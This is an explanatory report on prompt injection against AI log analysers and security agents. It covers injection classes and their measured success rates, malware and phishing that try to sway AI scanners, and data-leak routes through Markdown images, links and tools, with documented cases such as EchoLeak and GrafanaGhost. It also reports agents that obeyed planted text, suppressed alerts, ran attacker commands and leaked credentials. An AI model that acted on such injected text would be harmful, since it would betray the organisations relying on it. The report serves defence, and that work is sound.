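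Log text that records a visitor's action is better evidence than log text that only repeats a visitor's claim. If a visitor asks for the account list, the server's record of that request is good evidence that it happened. A sentence saying that an administrator approved the request is only an outsider's word, which an attacker can write as easily as anyone else. The claim may occasionally be true, since authorised testers sometimes label their traffic. It could justify checking the organisation's list of scheduled tests, but it should not count as proof of approval. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) makes the same distinction for language-model systems in general: untrusted content can inform a task but cannot authorise a departure from it.

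Researchers have proposed several related definitions. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) gave an early formal definition and a way to measure separation from a model's outputs. The definition in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) is the closest to the requirement here. It requires an agent's decision to depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. This covers persuasion as well as commands, and one of the examples given is a paper containing self-praise meant to sway an automated reviewer.

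Pant and colleagues define a similar property but apply it cautiously, mainly treating two inputs as equivalent when they differ only in encoding, such as when one is a disguised spelling of the other. That version of the test would not catch a false approval written in plain English, because the approval adds new content.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with an imaginary one whose model never obeys untrusted content. This avoids having to specify what information the agent may release for each task. The comparison works better for agents that take actions than for verdicts about logs, because a model that never obeys instructions in a log could presumably still base its verdict on false statements in it.

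*AgentSecBench* (2026) shows how to turn a definition of this kind into an experiment by holding the trusted instruction fixed, changing the untrusted text and checking whether a protected outcome changes. For a log analyser, the tester compares a record containing injected text with its clean control. Because a model's answers vary, the tester should run both versions many times and compare how often each verdict appears.

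### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen a similar problem in SQL injection, where an application builds a database command by pasting in what a visitor typed. If the visitor types characters that have a special meaning in SQL, the database may read part of the input as a command.

Parameterised queries cured this. The developer writes the command with a placeholder:

```
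SELECT * FROM logins WHERE username = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the username, so whatever the visitor typed can only be a value to search for. This works because SQL has a strict grammar, and the database's parser can identify unambiguously which parts are commands. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) contrasts this with language models, whose interpretation of text is probabilistic and hard to inspect.

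The software joins the system prompt and the logs into one token sequence, and the language model interprets all of it. This happens even if the interface looks like a parameterised query, with one slot for the system prompt and another for the logs.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has changed its emphasis when comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the agency had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. He writes that a model makes no internal distinction between data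 and instructions, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

He recommends thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should limit what it can do and accept that some risk will remain. If an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. Developers built SQL into many websites before they dealt with injection, and years of breaches followed. He fears the same will happen with language models.

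Practitioners quoted in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) broadly supported the advice. Some later researchers still find the comparison useful. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) says the comparison has "real merit" and suggests that prompt injection probably needs a similar separation of instructions from data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, group both problems with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. They argue that changing the system's structure worked better against the older problems than trying to recognise malicious input.

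The two sides disagree less than the NCSC's title suggests. Narisetty and colleagues accept that natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, and conclude that the separation must happen outside the model. David C also recommends safeguards in ordinary code. The two sides still disagree about whether future models could have an internal boundary between commands and data.

The proof by Pant and colleagues leaves that possibility open, because it does not apply to designs that enforce separation. *ASIDE* (2025), an early attempt at such a design, gives data tokens a different numerical representation from instruction tokens, so the model can distinguish the two from the start. Pant and colleagues count it as the kind of separation they call for. That seems generous, because they argue elsewhere that knowing where text came from does not stop the text from influencing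 the result, and ASIDE's data tokens still pass through the same attention as the instructions.

Even if a log analyser perfectly separated instructions from data, false statements in the logs could still mislead it. A parameterised query stops a visitor's text from becoming a command, but it does not check whether the text is true. A database can store a false name without harm, but a log analyser has to draw conclusions from what outsiders write. It could follow no instructions from the logs and still accept a false claim of approval. The comparison with SQL injection therefore fits harmful actions better than wrong verdicts. Ordinary code can block an unauthorised firewall change, but it cannot easily tell whether a summary understates an attack.

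The table below shows how each weakness helps the attacker achieve the three aims. "Wrong verdict" includes what Seymour calls denial of analysis, where injected text prevents an agent from reaching any conclusion.

| Weakness | Wrong verdict | Data leak | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data share one token sequence | Text in a record competes with the analyst's question | Text in a record asks for confidential data | Text in a record asks for a tool call |
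| The model judges authority from wording | A false approval excuses an attack | A request for data seems to come from an analyst | An order seems to come from someone in charge |
| Records share a context | One record changes how the model reads another | Other systems' or customers' records are within reach | Forged records implicate an innocent machine |
| The log analyser has rights the attacker lacks | Not required | The model can read data that an outsider cannot | The model can change systems that an outsider cannot |
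| People and software trust the output | Someone closes the case, or a program does | A link or ticket carries data out | Other software runs the model's commands |
| Injected text stays in storage | The record misleads later investigations | A later query brings in more sensitive data | A later agent has more powerful tools |

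## Attacks that change the verdict on logged activity

Injected text changes a log analyser's verdict at measured rates ranging from 0% to 100%, depending on what the text imitates, what task the model is doing and how researchers define success.

### Four kinds of wrong verdict

The directory traversal request from the earlier sections apparently gave a visitor a server's account list. Four errors in the report about this request could help the attacker.

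| Wrong verdict | What the report might contain | How it helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | A note about routine downloads, or no mention of the request | Nobody investigates |
| False alarm | A warning that a payroll computer is infected | The team investigates or disconnects an innocent machine |
| Altered fact | A correct account of the attack with a false source address | The team blocks the wrong address |
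| Overload | An error, a refusal or an unfinished report | The request goes unexamined, or waits in a queue |

Suppression is the hardest of these to notice, because nobody has a reason to reopen a closed case. Wilson, in *The Weight of Evidence*, built a triage agent and altered one piece of evidence per trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning still read coherently. An analyst who checked only that reasoning would probably accept the verdict. Wilson recommends monitoring silent closures before noisy escalations.

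A false alarm at least attracts attention, and the original records can disprove it. Nakajima planted text that made a forensic agent report a legitimate browser-update task as malicious and invent reasons for the finding (*The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk for the Black Hat security conference). The payroll computer in LevelBlue's Windows demonstration is another example of a false alarm.

An attack can alter facts in a report that otherwise looks right. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, one summary described a critical anomaly in the tone an analyst would expect, then gave the attacker's email address as the contact for reporting it. A test that checked only whether the summary raised an alarm would have passed it.

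The harm from overload depends on the software around the model. If that software treats a missing verdict as harmless, overload has the same effect as suppression. If it passes the record to a person, the attacker has only taken up some of the team's time. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), the security company ESET advises treating a missing output as a reason for further checks.

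### Commands and misleading evidence

Injected text can also mislead a model without giving it a command. It can falsely claim that the activity was approved, or hide the signs of an attack among harmless, irrelevant text.

The clearest real examples come from email. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described phishing messages with large amounts of harmless text hidden from human readers. One message included the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in size-zero type, and another included a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Neither passage was addressed to a model or contained a request. The senders presumably hoped this much innocent text would outweigh the few suspicious signals.

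Sublime's product caught both messages. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week but had not seen the method work. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions, which make headlines, made up less than 1% of what Sublime observed.

Padding is common, but its target is often unclear. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) summarises research by the security company Barracuda, which found more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text meant to get past both traditional and AI-based filters. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for prompt injection hidden in invisible characters and instead found finance-themed phishing that used the same characters to evade filters. Spammers padded messages to fool statistical filters long before language models existed, so padded messages can't all be counted as attacks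 on language models.

An outsider could hide one malicious request in a network log by making hundreds of ordinary visits around it. Retrieval might then miss the malicious record, or the model might mention it only briefly in a summary of normal traffic. A filter for injected commands would not flag the ordinary visits. Pandey and Bhujang's experiment does not cover this attack, because each of their published examples contains a command or a forged conclusion.

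### The Watchtower experiment

Pandey and Bhujang's *Poisoning the Watchtower* is still the most informative test of verdicts about logs. Their program generated 200 records for each task, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious records showed SQL injection, directory traversal, logins with stolen passwords, command injection, scanning and DNS tunnelling (smuggling data out through name lookups). The program injected text into one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field in each malicious record and left the harmless records unchanged. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then analysed the records one at a time.

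The researchers compared four classes of injected text:

- A crude override orders the model to disregard its instructions.
- False authority is a message that claims to come from an administrator or a security team leader who has cleared the activity.
- Imitated structure makes the log appear to end early and adds a forged conclusion.
- Fake encoding puts an ordinary override behind a label for encoded text, in order to confuse filters that search for keywords. The words themselves stay readable, so the experiment did not test genuinely encoded text.

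The researchers tried four defence modes on each of the model's three jobs: labelling a record, summarising it and recommending a response. In the undefended mode, the system prompt gave the model only its role, and the software pasted the log fields into the user's message. The tagged mode put each field inside tags and warned the model that the values were untrusted data. The filtered mode kept the tags and the warning, and added a filter that replaced likely injection text before the model read it. The constrained mode kept the tags and the warning but not the filter, and forced the output into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

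An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious record benign. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation. An attack on a summary succeeded if the model accepted the injected instruction, left out the logged attack or concluded that the activity was harmless when the record contradicted this. The table gives the share of the 120 malicious records on which each attack succeeded. It omits fake encoding, which failed every time.

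| Job | Injected text | Undefended | Tagged | Filtered | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Crude override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Crude override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
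| Recommendation | Crude override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Averaged over the four classes and three jobs, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages make the model look safer than it was, because half of the attacks included hardly ever worked and a competent attacker would not choose them. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about half to just under a quarter, and the filter did about as well as constrained output.

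Crude overrides are probably the best-known form of prompt injection, and Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have trained models to resist the familiar wording. A security team that tested its labelling system only with crude overrides would have wrongly concluded that the system was safe.

The reason false authority worked is less clear. The published example combines a claim that someone has approved the activity with a command to mark it benign. The crude override contains a command without such a claim, and it failed at labelling. This suggests that false authority worked mainly because of the claim, but the override may also have failed because its wording was familiar to the model. Testing the claim alone would settle the question.

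With constrained output, false authority unexpectedly changed labels more often, succeeding 33% of the time compared with 15% with tags alone. The margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points for each rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the constraint applies only after the model has read the false claim. That explains why the constraint didn't help, but not why the attack succeeded more often than with tags alone. Perhaps the fixed labels turned some hedged answers into "benign". This is hard to check because the paper describes the choice as binary in one place and lists three labels in another.

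### Why summaries fared worst

Imitated structure succeeded on 96% of undefended summaries but only 17% of undefended labels. Labelling a record means answering one question, and the signs of an obvious attack point to one answer. Summarising it involves choosing what to mention, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and injected text can influence each choice. The forged conclusion may also work particularly well against summaries because the model can repeat it almost unchanged.

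Differences in scoring explain only a little of the gap. A summary counted as a failure if it left out the attack, but a label counted as a failure only if it was "benign", so downgrading a malicious record to "suspicious" did not count. The researchers tallied these downgrades separately and found them in fewer than 8% of cases in every labelling condition, far too few to close a gap of 79 percentage points.

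Labelling was sometimes more vulnerable than summarising. Without defences, injected text that claimed false authority worked on 68% of labels and 49% of summaries. A team would therefore need to test a labelling system with several kinds of injected text before assuming it is the safer choice.

Failed summaries are also hard to detect automatically. When attacks used imitated structure and no defence was in place, 96% of summaries failed, but none carried an explicit benign label. Most of the failures left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that a monitor checking only for benign labels would miss nearly all successful attacks on summaries.

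The one failed summary printed in the paper contains the word "benign", so a plain word search might catch somewhat more failures than the paper's count implies, but it still couldn't detect an omission. To detect omissions, a program has to compare the summary with the original records, for example by checking that the summary mentions every high-severity alert in the batch.

### Missing controls and an older model

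The study reports no clean control, so it does not show how many of the same malicious records gpt-4o-mini would miss without injected text. Fake encoding provides partial evidence because it failed on all 120 records in every condition, meaning the model still recognised the attacks. The ordinary miss rate was therefore probably close to zero, and the injected text probably caused nearly all the missed detections in the table. This evidence is imperfect because odd text in a field may make a record look more suspicious than a clean one.

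The published tables also leave out results for the 80 harmless records. The researchers included these records to detect any defence that labels everything malicious, but they give no false-alarm rates. Some of the improvement from 26.6% to 11.8% may have come with more false alarms, which would be a serious drawback in a SOC that already has too many alerts.

The results come from one small model, about two years old when the paper appeared in May 2026, and from records that a program generated from templates. Real logs contain truncated values, parsing errors and vendor-specific fields, any of which could help or hinder an attack. Other models may behave very differently. *LogJack* tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs, and the same attacks succeeded between 0% and 86.2% of the time, depending on the model.

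Earlier results are also a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed. Pandey and Bhujang calibrated a simulated analyst to published findings on prompt injection. Crude overrides succeeded on 92% of undefended labels in the simulation, but on 0% with the real model. Across the conditions for each job, the simulated and real success rates correlated only weakly to moderately (0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations).

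### LogInject and the problem of comparing rates

Karanjai and colleagues used a much larger set of records, the LogInject-1.0 benchmark, which contains 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. They tested three production models against attacks with four aims: concealing activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking control of the output. Under baseline conditions, the attacks' success rate averaged 83.4% across the models and reached 88.2%. Splitting the injected text across several entries, as described earlier, worked slightly less often than this average.

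The researchers then combined input filtering, a stricter prompt and output checks, which reduced attack success by 90.4%, to 8.4%. That reduction was probably measured from the higher baseline of 88.2% rather than the 83.4% average, which would have left about 8.0%.

LogInject's average of 83.4% and the Watchtower study's 26.6% measure different things. The Watchtower average includes crude overrides and fake encoding, which rarely or never worked. LogInject includes attacks that aim to extract information, which the Watchtower study did not test. The two studies also used different models and records.

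Even within the Watchtower study, the result depends on the definition of success. The same undefended summaries with imitated structure score 0% if success requires an explicit benign label and 96% if it includes omitting or softening the attack. A fair comparison between the two studies would need to test both sets of injected text with the same models, records and scoring rules. The 8.4% that remained in LogInject and the 11.8% in the Watchtower study therefore don't show which set of defences is better.

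### How the analyst's request affects the result

Nakajima's experiment suggests that an attack can succeed or fail depending on how the analyst words the request. The agent investigated computers through Velociraptor, a tool that collects forensic evidence. Nakajima assumed an attacker who had already compromised a Windows machine, a stronger position than that of an outsider who can only send web requests. The injected text, placed in the settings of a scheduled task, combined imitated structure with false authority and asked the agent to report that the scan had found no threat. A second demonstration put the text in headers that a web server returned, and the agent then left suspicious network communications out of its findings.

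To measure suppression, Nakajima gave four models four versions of a request to review scheduled tasks, with 50 trials for each combination. The most formal version set out the steps and required an answer in JSON. The other three were progressively more casual. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Wording of the request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
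|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed JSON format | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

Qwen3-235B resisted every attack when the request used the fixed format, but resisted none when the request was for a concise evaluation. Analysts who type quick questions into a chat window probably phrase them more casually than the fixed format, so the fixed-format results may overstate the resistance a SOC would see in ordinary use.

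Nakajima attributes the low rates to the fixed format, but the formal request differed in other ways too. It listed signs of suspicious activity to look for, and its sample answer marked the machine as suspicious. A model that copied the sample would have resisted every attack in this test, but it would also have raised a false alarm on every clean machine. The slides give no results for clean machines, so copying remains a possible explanation. In the Watchtower study, false authority still succeeded on a third of the labels when the output was constrained.

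### Attempts to sway AI security tools in practice

Attackers have started to tailor their work to the models that may examine it. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) calls the methods malware authors are developing to do this "AI-analysis evasion".

An early example appeared in June 2025, when somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained a crude prompt telling a language model to ignore its earlier instructions and report no malware. Check Point tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither complied. The program looked half finished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the prompt.

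Several later attacks tried to overload AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes a program that SentinelLabs, the research arm of security company SentinelOne, links to North Korea. The program contained 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, memory errors and repeated failures, apparently to make an AI triage tool stop its analysis.

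ESET found a simpler method in an attack on a Ukrainian organisation. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) explains that a Russia-aligned group had added a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon to a malicious script. The comment did nothing when the script ran, but was meant to trigger the model's safety rules so that the model would refuse to analyse the rest of the script. ESET calls this technique GuardBreaker (*GuardBreaker*, 2026).

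Хакер (2026), a Russian security magazine, dates similar text in malicious Python packages to June 2026. ITmedia, summarising ESET's report, adds that one prompt told the model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. Another package contained a single phrase repeated tens of thousands of times to fill the model's context window. These methods could also work in logs. For example, a record that caused a refusal might stop the analysis of every other record in the same batch, which is one way to achieve what Seymour calls denial of analysis.

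Phishing emails contain similar attempts. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports on a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text that instructed an "LLM" to classify the email as benign. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* covers a campaign whose hidden prompts could make a model reason at length and delay its verdict.

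*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a more elaborate case, a phishing email that Sublime's product flagged as malicious. The injected text was presented as data about the user's open browser tabs and written in the first person, as if the model were already describing its own analysis. Scholten and Filar believe the attacker was trying to distract an AI scanner from the phishing link. But the text contained no request for a harmless verdict, so it might also be left over from an AI assistant that the attacker used to write the email.

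These cases are good evidence that attackers are trying to influence AI security tools, but weak evidence that they succeed. Check Point and Sublime saw the attempts fail. Infosecurity Magazine and Help Net Security describe what the attackers intended but do not name any tool that the attackers fooled. Security companies also tend to publish the attacks their products caught, so successful attacks may be missing from the public record.

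### Real cases in network logs

In no confirmed case has an attacker changed a verdict through a network log. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) states that the attacks through firewall and error logs that SC Media reported from DEF CON 34 were all laboratory tests. LevelBlue calls its own demonstrations proofs of concept. The nearest thing to a real case is in wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, where a site owner describes injected text in his own web server's log. The agent that read the log did not follow the text, and the account has not been independently confirmed.

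The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attackers have not targeted logs. Organisations rarely share their logs, whereas anyone can upload a suspicious program to a public scanning service, and email security companies inspect messages for many customers at once. A successful attack can also suppress the alert that would have led an analyst to the record. However, the injected text usually stays in storage, so a SOC can search its old logs for full sentences in fields that normally hold a browser name, a web address or a username.

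## Attacks that make the model leak data

Stealing data with injected text takes one more step than changing a verdict, because the attacker must mislead the model and also get the data to somebody outside the organisation. Researchers have demonstrated this extra step less often than misleading the model, and defenders can block it more reliably.

### What a log analyser can reveal

Extracting information was one of the four aims in the LogInject tests, and logs can contain a lot of sensitive information. People sometimes type a password into the username box by mistake, and the server may record it as the username of a failed login. Some applications put access tokens (strings that work like temporary passwords) in web addresses, which servers and proxies then log. Many records also link a named employee to the websites they visited.

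Logs can help an intruder even when they contain no credentials. Internal addresses and machine names show how the network is laid out. Alerts show which detection rules the SOC uses, and an attacker who learns that a rule fires after ten failed logins can stop at nine. If a firm monitors several customers with one log analyser, a retrieval step that fails to separate their records can put one customer's records into a prompt about another.

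The system prompt is usually less sensitive, but an attacker who obtains it would know the labels, the output format and the available tools, and could write later injections to match. Because it can leak, developers should keep passwords and keys out of it.

An agent with search tools can also fetch data that was not in the original prompt. Grafana, a widely used monitoring platform with an AI assistant, typically holds financial metrics, customer records and data on the state of an organisation's systems, according to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*. An inventory of what could leak should include everything the model's tools have permission to read.

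### The three conditions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a language model: the system has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it has a way to send data out.

A log analyser meets the first two conditions by design because it reads an organisation's private records, including parts that strangers wrote. Whether it can leak data to an outsider therefore depends mostly on the third condition.

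Meeting all three conditions makes a leak possible but not certain. For one attempt, the probability is

```
P(leak) = P(the model reads the injected text)
        × P(the model obeys, if it reads the text)
        × P(the data gets out, if the model obeys)
```

Suppose the model reads the injected text in 60% of attempts, a filter and careful training limit it to following the injected instructions in 5% of those cases, and the channel for sending data out always works. The chance of a leak is then 3% per attempt. Tenable points out that an attacker without an account can send the same request to many organisations' public services at once. Among 1,000 organisations with such an analyser, the attacker could expect about 30 leaks.

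Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security and attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. By contrast, software that never loads outside images cannot leak data through them, however the attacker words the instruction. Willison observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the dozens of flaws he had collected, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

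Vendors cannot do this for combinations of tools they did not put together. One tool might read private records, another might read outsiders' text and a third might send messages, and someone reviewing each tool separately could find nothing wrong. These abilities can also be split between two models. A log summariser with no network access might copy injected text into a ticket that is later read by an agent with access to private data and the web.

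### The ways out

Many dashboards and chat windows display a model's answer as Markdown, a notation for writing headings, links and images in plain text. To display an image, the reader's browser sends a request to the address given in the answer. If the model has copied private data into that address, the request sends the data to whoever runs the server.

| Way out | How it carries data | What a person has to do |
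|---|---|---|
| Link in a summary | The link's address contains the data | Click the link |
| Image in a summary | The image's address contains the data, and the browser requests it automatically | Open the summary |
| Web request by a tool | The agent puts the data in the address or body of the request | Nothing beyond starting the agent |
| Message or ticket | The agent writes the data somewhere the attacker can read | Nothing, if the agent may send without approval |
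| Answer displayed to the wrong person | The reader sees records that they have no right to see | Read the answer |

These routes can combine, because a message that stays inside the company may contain a link or an image. Some chat programs automatically fetch a linked page to show a preview, so nobody has to click. *Datadog Bits AI Agent Security Risks*, a rating of one monitoring assistant by the security vendor Adversa AI, notes that Slack, Jira and GitHub interpret the assistant's output as Markdown. Adversa AI found no documentation of a step that cleans the output first, but one may exist, so a buyer would have to ask or test.

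Blocking one way to leak data leaves others open, as Tenable showed with Google's Gemini assistant. Google had already restricted links and images in Gemini's answers, so the researchers tried its tool for reading web pages. Gemini refused a plain instruction to send the user's saved information to an outside site, but a reworded version worked, and Tenable's server received a request containing the mock victim's data. Google has since blocked this method. Gemini is a general assistant, but an agent that investigates alerts may have a similar tool.

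Security analysts routinely look up the reputation of suspicious web addresses, and a log analyser may have a tool for this. If the tool visits the address, or just looks up its domain name, injected text could leak private data by asking the model to check an address that contains it. The lookup would resemble normal investigation. None of the product flaws below used this method, but it follows from how such tools work.

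A person can also leak the data. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, the summaries included advice to report the incident to the attacker's email address. An analyst who followed that advice would send the attacker the details, and no restriction on the model's own connections would stop that.

### Gemini Cloud Assist

The best-documented flaw in a log assistant is in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. Tenable published it as advisory TRA-2025-10 on 19 March 2025. Text injected into a request's User-Agent header put a phishing link in the assistant's summary of the log entry.

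The victim could trigger the attack by pressing the button that explains a log entry, or without selecting the poisoned entry at all, by asking any question that made the assistant look through the logs, such as one about the latest execution of a cloud function. Seeing the full entry took another click, which few people would make before reading a summary meant to save them from reading the entry.

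In Tenable's demonstration, the attacker obtained the victim's credentials through a link that the assistant displayed, not from the logs. The victim had to click the link, trust the page that opened and supply the credentials. The assistant helped mainly by presenting the attacker's link as part of Google's own analysis.

The advisory also warns that attackers might exploit the systems connected to Gemini, which would be more serious. In a longer account from September 2025, Tenable describes how injected text might tell the assistant to list the organisation's publicly reachable assets, or errors in its access permissions, and put the results in a link. Tenable writes that this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query the asset inventory. The researchers had shown that log text could place a link in a summary, and they had put a user's private data in a link in a different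 Gemini product. They did not report making Cloud Assist run an asset query on instructions from a log, so this part remains a plausible prediction.

Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024. Google fixed it in March 2025, and log summaries have since shown a link's address only as ordinary text. This should work well against the predicted leak, because the reader would have to copy an address that visibly contains the organisation's data. It is less effective against phishing, because a convincing address still looks convincing as text.

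### Other disclosed flaws

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, disclosed a flaw in Grafana's assistant in April 2026 and named it GrafanaGhost. According to SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, the injected text made the assistant display an image from the attacker's server, and the request for that image contained the victim's data. Noma says that this happened in the background, without any action by a user.

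Grafana Labs disputes this. Its security chief told CyberScoop that the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow instructions in the logs, even after the assistant warned about them. The company acknowledges a problem in the component that displays images, which it has fixed, and reports no evidence that attackers exploited it.

Grafana fixed the image component, which supports Noma's account of how data could leave the system. The fix does not settle how easily the assistant obeyed, and both companies have a commercial interest in that question. The assistant's readiness to obey is the second factor in the formula above, and it can change with each new model. The third factor, a route for the data to leave, was present until the fix and absent afterwards, whichever company is right.

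On 17 June, the SIEM maker Splunk (2026) disclosed a similar weakness in its AI Toolkit. The toolkit's agents could send web requests to any domain, because the default settings did not limit them to approved ones. A user with a low-privileged account could make the toolkit contact an attacker's server. Splunk says data could leak this way but reports no demonstration, and it rates the severity as medium. The advisory does not mention injected text. A log entry that misled such an agent could presumably have exploited the same weakness, but nobody has published a test of this.

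With Splunk's workaround for older versions, such a limit can fail unnoticed. An administrator has to list the approved domains and check that a separate setting enforces the list. If that setting is off, the software ignores the list and agents can connect anywhere.

Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft tool that helps engineers keep cloud services running, exposed data without any injected text. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) places the flaw in the gateway that relays the agent's messages. According to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)*, anyone with a free Azure account could eavesdrop on these messages, and researchers from the security company Enclave watched the agent return credentials for live web applications. Microsoft fixed the gateway, and customers did not have to do anything.

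Willison's three conditions do not cover this case, since the eavesdropper never had to influence the model. It was an ordinary access control failure, made more serious because the agent had collected logs, source code and credentials in one conversation. A team that tests only for prompt injection would miss it.

The clearest example of injected text causing a leak is Tenet's Datadog attack. Tenet's researchers used an exposed access token, of the kind described earlier, to plant a false urgent alert. When an engineer asked an AI coding agent to check for errors, the agent read the alert and ran the attacker's command. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that the agent, Claude Code, then sent out cloud credentials and other secrets stored on the machine. The success rate of this attack is unknown, because Tenet's claim of nine successes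 in ten attempts is about its Cloudflare attack.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes controlled tests in which more than 100 agents acted on false error reports sent to Sentry. An agent that runs an attacker's code can probably leak whatever is on the machine, but this figure doesn't show how many agents leaked data.

| Product | Did text in a log or alert start it? | Way out | Did data reach the researchers? |
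|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Cloud Assist | Yes | Link in a summary | Only what the mock victim typed in after clicking |
| Grafana's assistant | Yes | Image in an answer | Yes, according to Noma; Grafana disputes how easily |
| Splunk AI Toolkit | Not tested | Web request by an agent | No demonstration reported |
| Azure SRE Agent | No | Messages open to the wrong reader | Yes, credentials |
| Claude Code reading Datadog alerts | Yes | Command run by the agent | Yes, credentials and other secrets |
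| Coding agents reading Sentry errors | Yes | Command run by the agent | Tenet's count does not cover this |

Researchers report obtaining data directly from three of the six systems. One of those leaks involved no injected text, and the maker of another product disputes how the attack worked. The only source for the third, the Datadog case, is Tenet, a company that sells protection for agents. LevelBlue's demonstrations are not counted because the company mentions data theft only as something a real attacker would do next.

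### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is better evidence that data can leak without a click. The research group Aim Labs disclosed it in June 2025. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The attacker sent the victim an email containing injected text, and the victim did not have to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and its answer included an image whose address contained data from those documents. The victim's browser sent the data to the attacker when it requested the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

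A log analyser can have all the same parts. A log record takes the place of the email, neighbouring records take the place of the documents, and the SOC's dashboard displays the answer.

### Breaking the chain in the example request

Suppose a log analyser summarises the directory traversal request from 198.51.100.7 together with 20 other records, including a failed login where an employee typed a password as the username. The request's User-Agent contains an injected instruction to end the summary with an image from an outside server and to put any passwords the model has seen in the image's URL. If the model complies and the dashboard loads outside images, the password is sent to that server when an analyst opens the summary.

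Removing any one of the three conditions would prevent this leak, but the costs differ.

| Change | What it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete passwords and tokens before the model reads the logs | The most damaging private data | Software has to recognise them, and will miss some |
| Hide all usernames and internal addresses | Most of the remaining private data | The model has trouble connecting events |
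| Leave out the User-Agent and the requested address | The attacker's text in web logs | The evidence of the directory traversal disappears too |
| Display summaries as plain text | Links and images | Analysts have to copy an address instead of clicking it |
| Block outgoing connections except to approved sites | Most web requests by tools | Somebody has to maintain the list |

The easiest way to stop the leak is to display summaries as plain text, which takes a small change to the dashboard and removes no evidence. Analysts lose little, because many security teams already write suspicious addresses in a form that nobody can click by accident. With plain-text summaries, the model has no automatic way to send data out, provided that the analyser has no tools and only authorised staff can read its summaries.

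An analyser with tools also needs the limit on outgoing connections. Tenet recommends the same defence against its own attacks and says that denying outbound network access by default would by itself stop the data leak, according to Infosecurity Magazine. However, the limit has to work as intended. SC Media reports that Tenet also found a flaw in Claude Desktop that let a malicious document leak data even with the network restrictions switched on. Anthropic fixed the flaw before Tenet presented the work.

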